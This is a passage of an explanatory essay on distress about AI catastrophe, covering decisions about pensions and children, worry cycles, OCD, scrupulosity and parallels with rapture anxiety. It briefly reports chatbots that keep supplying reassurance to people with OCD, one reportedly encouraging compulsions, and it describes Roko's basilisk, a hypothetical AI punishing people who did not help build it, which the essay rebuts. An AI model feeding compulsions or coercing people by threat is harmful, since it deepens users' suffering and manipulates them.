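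There are better reasons for leaving college. A student who thinks the next few years will decide humanity's future may want to spend them working on the problem. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate whom Landymore also quotes, says that if AI will automate someone's career by the end of the decade, each year at college shortens that career by a year. His argument is about jobs and would hold even if extinction were impossible. But a contributor to *How do I plan my life*, also on the forum, strongly discourages almost anyone who wants an influential career from dropping out without an excellent alternative. The contributor suspects that employers may rely more on degrees, because AI will make it harder to tell applicants apart with a test.

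The pension post also describes a PhD student in machine learning who was frightened that AI would kill him, and lonely because nobody in his lab took the danger seriously. A year later he had quit the program and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him. If he was ever impaired, it was more likely before he quit than after.

Some young people may also have moral reasons for their choices. *Exaggerated fear of AI is causing real harm* describes high school students who are wary of AI because they have heard it might cause human extinction and "don't want to be a part of that". The essay presents their wariness as harm caused by fear, but a student who refuses to help build something she considers dangerous hasn't lost any ability, even if she is wrong about the danger.

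Decisions about children are even harder, and the savings formula doesn't help, because a child's life isn't something the parents consume. Suppose Daniel and his wife are considering a second child, and he thinks the child would have a one in ten chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. A couple who faced the same odds from an inherited disease might reasonably decide against having the child, or decide to have it because a life that may end early can still be well worth living. A doctor wouldn't treat either choice as a symptom.

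People unsure about having children because of AI also can't avoid the decision by waiting. They can't undo having a child, but if they wait ten years to see how AI turns out, they may no longer be able to have one. Freezing eggs gives a woman some extra time but doesn't guarantee a baby later.

### A test for decisions

A clinician or a worried friend can ask three questions about a decision like these.

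1. Does it follow from the probability the person states?
2. Did the person make it after deliberation?
3. Would the person revise it on new evidence?

A decision far out of proportion to a person's estimated probability of doom suggests that something other than the forecast is behind it. A woman who puts doom at 10 per cent and has emptied her pension may be in debt, or so frightened that the number no longer affects her choices. The decision needn't match the probability exactly, since Soares could defend saving very little by pointing to what he already has.

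Deliberation matters because panic makes a decision feel more urgent than it is. Suppose Owen cashed in his pension during a panic attack on the night of Jacob Coxon's resignation. Even if he could later find a probability of catastrophe that justified the decision, he didn't make it on that basis. Someone who has deliberated can usually say what she will do if the catastrophe doesn't come, and has probably discussed the plan with a person who disagrees. Decisions that are harder to reverse need more deliberation.

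Almost everyone will claim to be open to new evidence, so it is better to ask what a person did the last time she got some. If she expected a catastrophe by a year that has now passed, did she change her plans or only the date? The commenter who regretted his pension payments had at least changed his mind in response to a specific event, the release of two AI models.

Depression can distort the answers. If Marta's hopelessness pushed her estimate up to 95 per cent, giving up her pension would still follow logically from that estimate. A clinician should ask whether her estimate rose before or after her mood fell. Someone who fails the test isn't necessarily ill, because healthy people also leave university on impulse. A person can also pass the test with an absurd forecast, which is a reason to argue with her about AI but not to treat her.

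The test is most useful before an irreversible decision. A friend who doesn't know how dangerous AI is can still ask Owen to wait a month before touching his pension. Even if the chance of extinction within ten years is 50 per cent, the chance of it happening in that month is only about 0.6 per cent.

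## How worry about AI becomes self-sustaining or obsessive

Daniel puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten, as he did a year ago. He has read the books and decided what to do about his savings, yet most nights he goes over the same questions. Worry can continue without new information because the worrier's own responses do much to sustain it, and they work the same way whether the danger is real or imaginary.

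### The worry cycle

Suppose Daniel wakes at four and remembers a headline about a new AI model. The next hour might go like this:

1. The headline brings the danger to mind.
2. He asks himself "What if?", and each answer leads to another question. What if the model can improve itself? What if the company is hiding how dangerous it is? What if his daughter never grows up?
3. He tries to settle the matter by checking the news, rereading a forecast or waking his wife to ask whether she thinks they will be all right.
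4. He finds an article by a sceptic and feels better.
5. A few minutes later he thinks of an objection to the article, and the doubt returns.

The brief relief keeps the cycle going. People tend to repeat whatever makes an unpleasant feeling stop, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. Daniel learns that checking helps, so he is more likely to check the next night, and he never finds out that the fear would have faded anyway. The sceptic's article may be correct, but no article can rule out a catastrophe, so Daniel always has something left to doubt.

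*A cognitive model of pathological worry* (Hirsch and Mathews, 2012) explains the start of the cycle as a competition for attention between a person's current activity and thoughts of threat. In people prone to worry, habit strengthens the threatening thoughts, because they notice threats more readily and tend to interpret ambiguous information as bad news. When researchers read out words that sound alike, such as "die" and "dye", people with generalized anxiety disorder more often wrote down the threatening one. These differences are clearest when a threat is moderate or ambiguous, since almost everyone attends to an obvious one. AI news is often ambiguous. If a company delays a model, it may have become more careful, but a worrier will tend to assume that it has seen something frightening. The worry then takes up the attention he would need to turn to something else.

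Most people stop checking a stove once they see that it is off. Salkovskis and colleagues found that obsessional checkers rated more criteria as extremely important when deciding to stop, and relied on a feeling of "rightness" that other people didn't need. Someone reading AI forecasts will have trouble reaching that feeling, because there is nothing like a stove knob to look at. For *Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults*, Occhino-Moede, Sulivan-Pascual and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). One who searched for health information was usually "never satisfied, because, like different websites can say different things". Experts also disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, so someone who searches until the sources agree will never finish.

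Checking can also outlast the alarm that set it off. In *Free operant observing in humans*, participants could press a key to see which of two other keys would currently earn a reward. Healthy volunteers checked more once the researchers introduced punishments, and they kept checking long after the punishments stopped. Someone who began refreshing the news during the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation could easily still be doing it out of habit months later.

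### Why people keep worrying

Worry may persist because it helps people avoid something worse. The psychologist Thomas Borkovec noticed that people worry mostly in words, and that words about a disaster stir the body less than a vivid picture of it. In *The effect of worry on cardiovascular response to phobic imagery* (1990), Borkovec and Hu asked people who feared public speaking to imagine a frightening scene ten times. Before each attempt, one group relaxed, another thought about something neutral and a third worried. The worriers' hearts then reacted less to the scene than those of people who had relaxed. Daniel, similarly, may find it easier to read about training methods for an hour than to picture losing his daughter for a minute. But a person who never fully faces a frightening image has little chance to get used to it.

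A later version of this theory, contrast avoidance, holds that worriers keep themselves somewhat unhappy mainly to avoid a sudden drop in mood when bad news comes. *Validation of the Chinese version of the Contrast Avoidance Questionnaires* cites experiments and studies of daily life that support this. *Examining the Contrast Avoidance Model* quotes a questionnaire item that begins "I would rather feel bad now". A person who won't let herself enjoy a quiet month because the next AI model might be the dangerous one is doing the same thing. If the danger lasts for decades, she will have spent decades unhappy to lessen the shock of a catastrophe that may never happen.

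Another explanation is intolerance of uncertainty, a tendency to find not knowing unbearable and to keep worrying or checking to end it. *Intolerance of Uncertainty and Emotion Dysregulation as Predictors of Generalized Anxiety Disorder* describes the evidence for its role in GAD as particularly strong. Mosca, Lauriola and Carleton (2016), in *Intolerance of Uncertainty*, showed that it can change, at least briefly. They asked students to name something bad that might happen to them and work out its consequences, then gave them statements to read that made uncertainty seem either more or less tolerable. The students' intolerance shifted accordingly in both studies (43 and 169 participants). *Intolerance of uncertainty causally affects indecisiveness* reports a similar experiment, in which changing people's intolerance also changed how indecisive they were.

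Intolerance of uncertainty is linked to worry even when the danger is real. *Trait Intolerance of Uncertainty Is Associated with Decreased Reappraisal Capacity* reports that people who found uncertainty harder to bear worried more about COVID, with a moderate correlation of 0.35. AI forecasts are especially hard on such people because there is no equivalent of a negative COVID test. Some may even prefer to believe that doom is certain, because that would end the uncertainty.

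The psychologist Adrian Wells emphasizes what people believe about worry. *Assessing metacognitive beliefs about worry* describes his model, in which a person starts worrying because she thinks it helps her cope. Then she notices that she can't stop, and begins to worry about her worrying. She tries to suppress the thoughts, which tends to keep them going and confirms her belief that she has lost control. A father might believe that it would be negligent to stop following AI news, but also that following it is ruining his health. Hirsch and Mathews note that excessive worriers sometimes hold such contradictory beliefs.

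The belief that worry is useful is sometimes right. *When We Should Worry More* describes an experiment in which people watched a video about melanoma, a skin cancer, and then played a game in which they had to replace the contents of lost luggage. People who were more worried by the video tended to spend a larger share of their money on sun protection, with a correlation of 0.42. But worrying about things in general didn't have this benefit, and the participants, unlike Daniel, could buy something that protected them.

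One person's worry may fit all of these explanations. Hirsch and Mathews warned in 2012 that it was still unclear whether avoidance, intolerance of uncertainty and beliefs about worry cause excessive worry, accompany it or result from it. Experiments that change people's intolerance of uncertainty provide some evidence that it causes worry, but the changes were brief and the participants were students, so the results may not apply to people who have lain awake worrying for years.

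### Catastrophizing and being unable to stop

Catastrophizing means overestimating how likely or how bad an outcome is, or dwelling on the worst case as if it were settled. A chain of "what if" questions encourages it, because each step treats the one before as true. Suppose Daniel's chain has four steps, and each has a one in four chance of being true if all the earlier ones are. The chance that the whole story is true is

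(1/4)⁴ = 1/256

or about 0.4 per cent. By the time he reaches the end, the story may feel nearly certain. (His one in ten is higher because it covers every way a catastrophe could happen, not just the one he has imagined tonight.) Abramowitz, Abramovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Management of obsessive-compulsive disorder in adults*, describe a form of therapy aimed at a similar mistake, which its developers call inferential confusion. Patients learn to notice when they have started treating an imagined possibility as a real probability.

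There is another mistake that a friend can spot without knowing how dangerous AI is. If Daniel's estimate is sound, he shouldn't expect next month's news to raise it on average, because if he did, he should raise it now. Suppose he sees a 20 per cent chance of alarming news that would move his estimate from 10 to 14 per cent. A month without such news should then lower it to 9, because

0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 9 = 10

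A person who raises their estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe with every alarming headline but never lowers it in a quiet month is misjudging the probability, whatever the true figure is.

But someone can avoid both mistakes and still be unable to stop thinking about the danger. Daniel's estimate may be reasonable, and going over it forty times a week makes it neither more nor less accurate. A good article about the evidence may help someone who misjudges the probability, but it could become one more thing for Daniel to check.

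Critics of AI warnings often fail to distinguish extreme forecasts from compulsive worry. The forum post *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* asserts that some "AI doomers" compulsively consume AI news, which makes the threat seem more and more inevitable to them. This probably does happen to some people, but the post offers no data on how many, and a person can hold an extreme forecast without reading the news at all.

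### Obsessions about unanswerable questions

For some people the cycle becomes obsessive-compulsive disorder. Obsessions are intrusive, unwanted thoughts or images that cause distress, and compulsions are physical or mental acts that a person repeats to relieve it. To meet the DSM's criteria, the symptoms must take up a lot of time (for example, more than an hour a day) or cause significant distress or impairment. According to Abramowitz and colleagues' review, about 2.3 per cent of adults have the disorder at some point in their lives.

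According to the review, nearly everyone has strange or alarming thoughts from time to time and dismisses most of them. A person with OCD takes such a thought as a sign of danger, or of something terrible about herself, and performs a ritual to make herself safe. The ritual keeps her from learning that the distress would have passed without it. It also reminds her of the fear, much as checking the locks makes a person think of burglars.

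In one form of obsessive-compulsive disorder, the obsessions concern questions that nobody can answer. Abramowitz, Juel and colleagues (2026), in *To Be or Not to Be—That Is the Obsession*, define existential obsessions as persistent, intrusive doubts about matters such as the nature of reality, identity, free will and death. They consider this form understudied and divide it into metaphysical, ontological, deterministic and thanatological (death-related) obsessions. Many people enjoy wondering whether they have free will, but a person with an existential obsession feels she must find out before she can get on with her day.

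AI has begun to appear in such obsessions. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for people with OCD. Thirty-five described obsessions about AI, and she classed 16 of these as existential. One poster had been reading the news and feared that AI would "destroy the world" (Barkhuff reworded all the posts to protect the posters). Other existential posts were about lost livelihoods or whether machines would copy everything that makes people human, so fewer than 16 concerned catastrophe. Barkhuff selected the posts that the site's search ranked highest, coded them alone and relied on the posters' own statements about their diagnoses. Her study shows that obsessions about AI destroying the world occur, but not how common they are.

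Evidence already bears on whether AI will kill everyone, and people may one day know the answer, whereas the question of whether free will exists may be unanswerable. But nobody can settle the AI question tonight, so a person who needs certainty about it before she can sleep can't get it, much like someone trying to prove that she isn't dreaming.

Suppose Hana, an accountant, spends three hours a night reading about AI. She might be studying the subject or performing a compulsion, and the people Occhino-Moede and colleagues interviewed often found it hard to tell the difference in their own searching. A clinician could ask what Hana would do differently if she found the answer, and whether she can stop when she planned to. The DSM describes compulsions as acts that either have no realistic connection with what they are meant to prevent or are clearly excessive. A psychiatrist doesn't need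 a view on superintelligence to recognize that repeatedly refreshing a web page won't prevent it.

Chatbots can make the habit worse. In the International OCD Foundation's *OCD Newsletter* (2026), the psychologist Jordan Karr lists compulsively checking the news for a feared event among common "digital reassurance traps". Karr points out that a skilled therapist will recognise when more reassurance would do harm, while a chatbot will keep providing it at any hour. But chatbots aren't consistent about this. One poster in Barkhuff's study reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering such questions, and another reported that AI had encouraged compulsions.

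### Treatment without settling the forecast

The best-established psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention (ERP). A patient deliberately approaches what she fears, in small steps, and refrains from the ritual that normally relieves her. Someone afraid of germs might touch the floor and then not wash her hands. Treatment usually takes 12 to 20 sessions. In one trial cited in a review by Abramowitz and colleagues, the average score of 28 patients on a 40-point severity scale fell from 25.3 to 11.4 after treatment, and was 10.9 six months later. About one patient in five doesn't respond, and roughly 15 per cent of those who start drop out.

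ERP may seem to depend on the fear being false. According to the review, patients learn from each exercise that the feared outcome is less likely than they expected and that the distress is temporary and manageable. A woman who touches the floor and stays healthy learns that doing so is less dangerous than she feared. Hana can't learn that AI is safe by leaving her phone in the kitchen, because surviving until Thursday is almost no evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2035.

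Hana can still learn that the distress passes. She may predict that if she doesn't check the news, she will lie awake until dawn or the fear will keep rising until she can't bear it. By morning she will know whether she was right. Her belief about AI doesn't have to change, because the exercise tests only what she believes about going without reassurance.

Karr suggests several exercises that would suit Hana. She could wait five minutes before giving in to the urge to check, and lengthen the delay each time. She could write out the worst case in detail without looking anything up afterwards. When the fear comes, she could answer it with "maybe that will happen, maybe not", which is true whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand or one in two. Karr also recommends agreeing with the obsession by replying "Sure, that is true!" This seems a poor choice for fear of AI, because a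 patient who already half believes that doom is certain would be repeating that mistaken belief to herself.

Therapists already use ERP with fears that are plainly true. OCD Center of Los Angeles' *Existential OCD* suggests that a patient repeat the sentence "One day I will die and I cannot know what comes next" and then resist seeking reassurance. The exercise isn't meant to disprove the fear. A version for Hana might be "AI may kill my family, and I can't find out tonight."

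Some treatments for OCD do address how likely the danger is. *Danger Ideation Reduction Therapy for Obsessive-Compulsive Checking* (Vaccaro, Jones and colleagues) describes a therapy that aims solely to lower the patient's expectation of danger and involves no exposure. Randomised trials support its use for compulsive washing, where a therapist can explain that a door handle is very unlikely to make someone ill. A therapist who used it for fear of AI would have to know that catastrophe was unlikely, and would be taking a side in a dispute among experts.

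The case for using ERP here rests on its success with other obsessions. Abramowitz and colleagues call for treatment trials for existential obsessions, and obsessions about AI catastrophe are newer still. Treatment could also go too far and leave Hana thinking that she must never read about AI. One of Occhino-Moede and colleagues' interviewees similarly distinguished hiding from the news, which makes OCD worse in the long run, from setting "healthy boundaries" with it. Reading one newspaper each morning would keep Hana informed enough to vote.

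### Scrupulosity

Scrupulosity is a form of OCD centred on sin, guilt or moral failure. It is best known in religious people, but a belief that the world is at stake can produce a secular version, in which any rest or spending seems like a moral failure.

About eight billion people are alive. If an hour of Hana's work lowered the chance of extinction by just one in ten billion, it would save 0.8 of a life on average. Three hours she spent at the cinema could then have saved more than two lives. The price of the ticket could have saved lives too, if it could have paid for someone else's work. By the same argument, she shouldn't sleep more than she has to or have lunch with her sister.

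The weakest part of the argument is the figure of one in ten billion, which Hana has made up. She can't know whether an extra hour of her work would lower the risk by that much or at all. She also ignores the effect of each hour on the others, even though a person who never rests will soon do worse work. But some moral philosophers do think that people should give up nearly everything they don't need while others are in danger, and Hana may share this strict view, which isn't a disorder.

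Henry, the safety researcher who gave away a third of his income and swore off dating, may simply be strict. He chose a rule that serves his aim, and once he has sent the money he has done what the rule requires. Someone acting on a compulsion doesn't get to finish. Hana buys a coffee, calculates how much good the money could have done, donates that sum, and then worries that she miscalculated and starts again. The donation may help somebody, but the recalculating doesn't, and she does it to get rid of the guilt. She would probably never tell a friend that drinking coffee was monstrous. If she can see that her rule applies only to herself, that is some evidence that it isn't really a moral belief.

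Other cases are much harder to judge. One of Barkhuff's posters tried so hard to avoid companies they disapproved of, including the makers of ChatGPT, that they had changed their computer's operating system. They felt stressed and alone, as if nobody else cared. A boycott like that could be a principled choice, a compulsion or some of both. Abramowitz and colleagues' review describes how a therapist can help a Muslim patient reduce excessive washing while keeping the washing that Islam prescribes. A therapist could likewise leave Hana's monthly donation alone and work on the recalculating.

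Some people fear that a future AI will punish them. In 2010, a user called Roko proposed on LessWrong that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped to create it. The prospect of punishment would give people a reason to help, so the AI would be created sooner. The threat could work only on people who had thought of it, so reading the post might put someone in danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of the idea, which became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical serpent that kills anyone who looks at it.

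The argument that a future AI will punish people who didn't help create it is weak. Once the AI exists, punishing them can't make it have existed any earlier, so it would be wasting resources unless it had some unusual reason to carry out the threat. It is just as easy to imagine an AI that punishes those who did help, and nobody could obey both. But the idea can easily become an obsession for a scrupulous person, because having the thought seems to put her at risk, and trying not to think about it brings it back. Reading one rebuttal is an ordinary way to learn that an argument fails. By the twentieth, she is reading for reassurance, and she would do better to answer the thought with "maybe, maybe not" and go to work.

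### Case reports and real dangers

Psychiatrists have begun to publish cases of obsessions about AI, but the best-known case differs from distress about AI catastrophe. In 2026, Haque and colleagues described a 21-year-old engineering student who had intrusive thoughts that an AI chatbot could read and monitor his mind. These thoughts gradually became almost delusional beliefs, and his doctors had to consider whether he was developing schizophrenia. He improved markedly with fluoxetine (an antidepressant), a low dose of risperidone (an antipsychotic), and cognitive behavioural therapy that included exposure and response prevention. Because he received all three, nobody can tell which helped.

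The student feared that a chatbot was already reading his mind. Chatbots can't do that, so his doctors could treat the belief as false. People distressed about AI catastrophe fear a future event that many well-informed people consider possible. The case shows that AI can become the subject of an obsession and that an obsession can gradually become a delusion. It isn't evidence that people who fear extinction are developing delusions too.

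*Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* describes another case, that of Tom, a 19-year-old student who was afraid that he would post death threats online. He hid his computer and phone under cloth or paper and kept checking that they were switched off. Tom feared what he might do with the devices, so a forecast about AI would have been irrelevant to him.

Obsessions about climate change offer a closer parallel. *The Impact of climate change on obsessive compulsive checking concerns* (Jones, Wootton and colleagues, 2012) reports on 50 people with compulsive checking who sought treatment at a Sydney clinic in 2008 and 2009. Fourteen of them, or 28 per cent, had concerns directly related to climate change. They repeatedly checked taps, stoves and light switches, as people with this form of OCD often do, but they wanted to avoid wasting water, gas or electricity, whereas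 most such patients fear causing a fire or a flood. Some also checked their pets' water bowls in case the animals died of thirst.

Climate change is a real danger, but these patients had attached it to a familiar ritual, and checking a tap thirty times is not a sensible response to it. The study is small, and because everyone in it already had compulsive checking, it can't show that news about the climate makes anyone ill. But it suggests that people with OCD draw their fears partly from whatever those around them are worried about. Mairwen Jones, who led the study, made a similar point about the 1950s fear of nuclear destruction, according to NZ Herald's *Threat of climate change dogs many people who suffer from anxiety disorders*. With AI catastrophe so often in the news, clinics will probably see more patients like Hana, whether or not the warnings are correct.

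The writer Samantha Jones, who has OCD, began checking taps more often after living through a flood in 2013. She doesn't think looking for leaks is unreasonable, and she expects extreme weather to become more common. She describes the problem as the time her checking takes, the distress she feels if she skips it, and the arguments it causes at home.

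## What religious end-times fear shows and where the comparison fails

Hana came to fear AI as an adult, by reading about it, whereas many American Christians learned to fear the end of the world as small children, from people they loved. Some of them have since left their churches and described what the fear did to them. Their accounts help show how dread of catastrophe can harm people and what might relieve it, though they have no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

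### How children learn to fear the rapture

Almond (2025), in *What is the rapture*, describes the rapture as the belief that Christ may descend at any moment and take all true believers, living and dead, up to heaven. Everyone else stays behind to face what many believers expect to be a time of terrible suffering. Willingham writes in *For some Christians, ‘rapture anxiety’ can take a lifetime to heal* that the doctrine draws heavily on one of Paul's letters to the Thessalonians, but its modern form dates only from the 1800s. It is most common in evangelical and fundamentalist churches, and Catholics and most mainline Protestants don't teach it.

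Rapture anxiety is fear of being left behind or punished when Christ returns. Willingham describes how April Ajoy, at thirteen, found her house empty and a pile of her mother's clothes on her parents' bed. She thought the rapture had come and tried to remember when she had last sinned. She also expected to die by guillotine, a detail from the 1972 film *A Thief in the Night*. Churches like hers presented such films, and later the *Left Behind* novels, as accurate accounts of what would happen.

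Religion News Service's *Is this when we disappear?* collects memories of end-times fear. As a schoolboy, Andrew Pledger came out of a bathroom on a trip to a farm, found nobody there, and ran around the yard screaming for his mother. Diana Frazier sobbed as a small child because she thought she would never marry or have children, then felt guilty because Christians were supposed to look forward to heaven. She later paused her education, partly because she thought Jesus could arrive at any time.

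Because only the saved would be taken in the rapture, a child had to keep working out whether she was one of them. Darren Slade, who studies religious trauma, told Willingham that some people feel they must repeat the prayer of salvation or confess their sins a certain number of times, which resembles scrupulosity. Others felt responsible for everyone they knew. Ettie Nabb grew up as a Jehovah's Witness, expecting Armageddon instead of the rapture. When her teacher had a baby, Nabb's mother told her it was her job to convert the teacher so the baby wouldn't die.

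Fear of the end times can outlast belief in them. Pledger no longer believes in the rapture, but he panicked recently when a plane flew low over his home. The therapist Mark Gregory Karris compares such "phantom ideas" to the sensations people feel in a missing limb. This is only a metaphor, but Pledger's panic shows why it can be a mistake to treat fear by arguing about the belief, since he had already changed his mind. Similarly, a person who became convinced that AI was safe might still wake at four in the morning.

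### What the labels rest on

Rapture anxiety is a popular phrase that no study has defined. In *End Times Author Reacts to CNN's Claim* (Hallowell, 2022), Jeff Kinley, who writes about the end times, said that he had never come across it and that prophecy ought to comfort people. ChurchLeaders' *Exvangelicals Cite 'Rapture Anxiety' as Source of Religious Trauma* reports that one critic wondered whether Satan had written the CNN article. Many believers do find the rapture reassuring, but the same doctrine can terrify some of the children in their congregation. Ajoy suggests that a preacher might never hear about this fear because a believer who admits to it risks being asked what she has done to be worried about.

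The psychologist Marlene Winell (2011) introduced the term "religious trauma syndrome" in *Religious Trauma Syndrome*, a series of articles for British therapists. She compared the condition to a combination of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and its complex form, which follows prolonged trauma. She applies the term to people struggling to leave an authoritarian religion, who may have been hurt both by what it taught and by losing their faith, friends and family when they left. Winell thinks such people are usually adapting to an enormous change rather than mentally ill.

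Winell's evidence comes mainly from her own clients and from former believers' accounts. In a 2021 talk, she acknowledged that there was very little empirical work on religious trauma and no long-term studies. She relied instead on research into childhood abuse and stress, which is a weak substitute because those studies didn't measure the effects of hearing about hell. Her clients also don't represent everyone who leaves a church, since people who feel fine afterward have no reason to see a therapist. So the accounts show that the harm can be severe, but not how often it happens.

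Neither the DSM nor the ICD lists rapture anxiety or religious trauma syndrome. A new diagnosis would have to identify something that existing ones miss. The British counselling association's *When faith turns harmful* notes that the symptoms of religious trauma often mirror those of PTSD. A clinician can already diagnose PTSD, depression or OCD in someone who fears the rapture, if the person meets the criteria.

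The DSM also has a category for problems that deserve a clinician's attention but aren't disorders. In September 2025 the American Psychiatric Association widened an entry in that category from "Religious or Spiritual Problem" to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem", according to the Human Flourishing Program (2025), the Harvard group that worked on the change. If an engineer is tormented by the thought that the AI she is building could kill people, her therapist might use this entry to record a moral struggle without diagnosing her with a disorder.

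### What happens when a date passes

Joshua Mhlakela, a South African preacher, said Jesus had told him in a dream that he would come for his church on 23 and 24 September 2025. The prediction spread widely on TikTok. The Jerusalem Post, citing American newspapers, says that some believers reportedly quit their jobs and moved to other states. The Public Domain Review's *The End of the World as We (Didn't) Know It* (2025) says only that some had "supposedly" sold their homes and cars.

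Hannah Gallman of Louisiana is one of the few people named in the coverage. According to Religion News Service's *RaptureTok shows how TikTok amplifies extreme corners of faith* (2025), she was fired that week, shortly after praying to be at home with her family for the rapture, so she isn't an example of someone who resigned to prepare. Her video about it drew 1.2 million views and a lot of mockery. IBTimes UK wrote of a wave of psychological distress among Mhlakela's followers afterwards, but nobody seems to have measured it.

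Several pastors who had promoted the date apologised, while Mhlakela urged patience, according to FaithTalk 970's *Pastors Apologize after False Rapture Predictions Fail to Materialize*. Other believers argued that the prophecy followed the Julian calendar and moved the date to October. After an earlier prediction failed in South Korea, the Dami Mission, the largest of the churches that had made it, dissolved itself and apologised to the nation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Leading 'Rapture' Church Disbands* (1992). Possibly thousands of believers in such churches had sold property, left their families, or quit school or work.

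The most famous study of a failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists joined the group, posing as believers. They reported that when no saucer came, Martin said she had received a message that the group's goodness had averted the flood. By their account, her followers then believed more firmly than before and began trying to win converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. He argued that people who had given up a great deal for the prophecy could relieve the discomfort by persuading others that it was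 true.

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed notes from Festinger's papers to dispute nearly every part of this story. The group had been seeking converts for months before the flood was due. Riecken, whom the members revered as "Brother Henry", helped to produce the behaviour he was there to observe. When the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. He then asked a leading follower, Charles Laughead, to help him with his doubts, and came back and announced that the doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message about the averted flood only after this. Another observer faked messages from aliens. The group soon broke up, and none of the 24 volumes of Martin's later teachings defends the prediction.

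Kelly also cites studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed predictions weakened the movement or its efforts to win converts. He thinks scholars have overestimated how often such groups survive, because the ones that collapse leave less to study.

Kelly's evidence that Martin "recanted" is weaker. She told a magazine editor that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. These remarks sound at least as much like rescuing the prophecy as abandoning it. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Kelly should have paid more attention to how their commitment to UFOs deepened afterwards. The psychologist Eddie Harmon-Jones writes in *Cognitive dissonance and journalism* that Festinger never predicted that a failed prophecy would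 always strengthen belief, and that many experiments support dissonance theory.

Martin's group is therefore no good reason to expect that people who predict an AI catastrophe will believe the prediction more strongly if it fails. Some might drop it, and others might give up the date but keep their general outlook, as Martin did with her belief in aliens.

### Whether taking AI risk seriously is like losing a religion

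Anna Salamon helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking. Over twelve years she talked with a few hundred people who were coming to believe that AI might transform or end human life. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), she guesses that coming to believe this is "often even more disruptive than is losing a childhood religion".

Salamon observes that people who lose their faith may become unsure whether it is worth getting out of bed or all right to care about their friends. Most atheists think both are worthwhile, but someone who has always connected them with God has to find new reasons. She saw the same thing in people who had begun to take AI seriously. Some had bought hot cocoa without a second thought when there seemed to be nothing important to do with the money, and now wondered whether buying it meant they didn't care.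 Others couldn't enjoy sitting on a beach with friends, lost interest in their jobs, or asked whether honesty still mattered when so much was at stake. Little of this is fear, so a questionnaire about anxiety might miss it.

Salamon also thinks that some of the disruption she saw came from her workshops' methods and not from the belief about AI. To help people think about AI, the workshops sometimes weakened habits that protect people from strange ideas and rash decisions, such as doing a task simply because it is one's job.

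Salamon says her comparison is an impression. She met these people largely because they were drawn to the subject, and she didn't follow a similar group of people leaving a religion. Commenting on her post, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz said that it sounded more like finding a religion, since it isn't puzzling for a new convert to give up cocoa for something supremely important. Ben Pace replied that losing faith in civilisation's ability to cope did feel like losing a religion, because it removed a safety net.

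Kaj Sotala had experienced most of the disruptions himself and traced them to an older sense of guilt and worthlessness. He had had the same thoughts when depressed friends leaned on him for help, and he recovered more fully once he dealt with those feelings. This suggests that a therapist should ask Hana whether she felt undeserving of rest before she heard of superintelligence. Pace's experience shows that disruption needn't cause lasting harm. At university he found it hard to spend time with anyone who didn't care about threats to humanity, and he marked his twentieth birthday by giving his friends a half-hour slide presentation on his life plan. He regards those difficulties as a passing stage and says the overall effect on his happiness was strongly positive.

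### Treating fear inside a faith

A therapist can treat a frightened believer without trying to talk her out of her religion. Suppose Naomi belongs to a church that teaches the rapture, and prays for salvation forty times a night in case an earlier prayer wasn't sincere. If her therapist tells her the rapture is a myth, she will probably quit therapy. He can instead ask what her church requires. It may teach that one sincere prayer is enough, in which case the other thirty-nine come from her anxiety.

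The therapist may not know what the church teaches, and Naomi may not trust him if he does. Therapists who treat religious obsessions therefore often consult clergy, with the patient's permission, though a pastor who frightens his congregation with talk of the tribulation would be a poor choice. Naomi's pastor can tell her that the church doesn't ask for repeated prayer. She then practises praying once and going to bed unsure whether she meant it, which is a form of exposure and response prevention. It's best if she asks the pastor only once, because otherwise she may start ringing him every night for reassurance. Catholic confessors have similarly long told scrupulous people to follow one confessor and not to confess the same sin again.

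Therapists have also adapted cognitive behavioural therapy for religious patients, for instance by using a patient's own scripture to question the thought that God can't forgive her. *Religion-Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reviews the techniques used in ten clinical studies. It shows that therapy can work with a patient's faith, but it covers religious patients in general, not people who fear the rapture.

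Hana has no pastor to ask about AI. No creed says what someone who believes in the danger must do, and no one has the authority to release her from a duty. But somebody who shares her belief could help her see which of her habits that belief supports. If Hana thinks she must read about AI for three hours every night, a safety researcher could tell her that her reading makes nobody safer, and that his own colleagues stop work in the evening. She may believe this more readily from someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent than from a therapist who thinks the danger is nonsense.

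Salamon says that talking to people who have "been there before" can be quite helpful. Nate Soares might seem suited to this because he expects a catastrophe and still tells people to enjoy a picnic, but he has also stopped saving for retirement, and Hana might copy that too. A researcher might have a much higher p(doom) than she does and frighten her more. If he wanted to recruit her, he would also have a reason to tell her that her guilt was justified. Salamon knew of at least one person who felt able to think about AI after a workshop and later decided that this had been a misjudgment.

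The therapist could reduce these risks by choosing someone with no job to offer and asking a narrow question in advance. The question should be what the belief requires of Hana, because a conversation about how likely catastrophe is may become one more search for certainty. A level-headed friend like Ruth might do as well as a famous researcher.

### Comparing the two fears

Rapture anxiety and AI doom distress are alike in some ways that matter for treatment, but the beliefs behind them are quite different.

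| | Rapture | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Early exposure | Usually begins in childhood, at home and in church | Has mostly begun in adolescence or later, though children now hear about it too |
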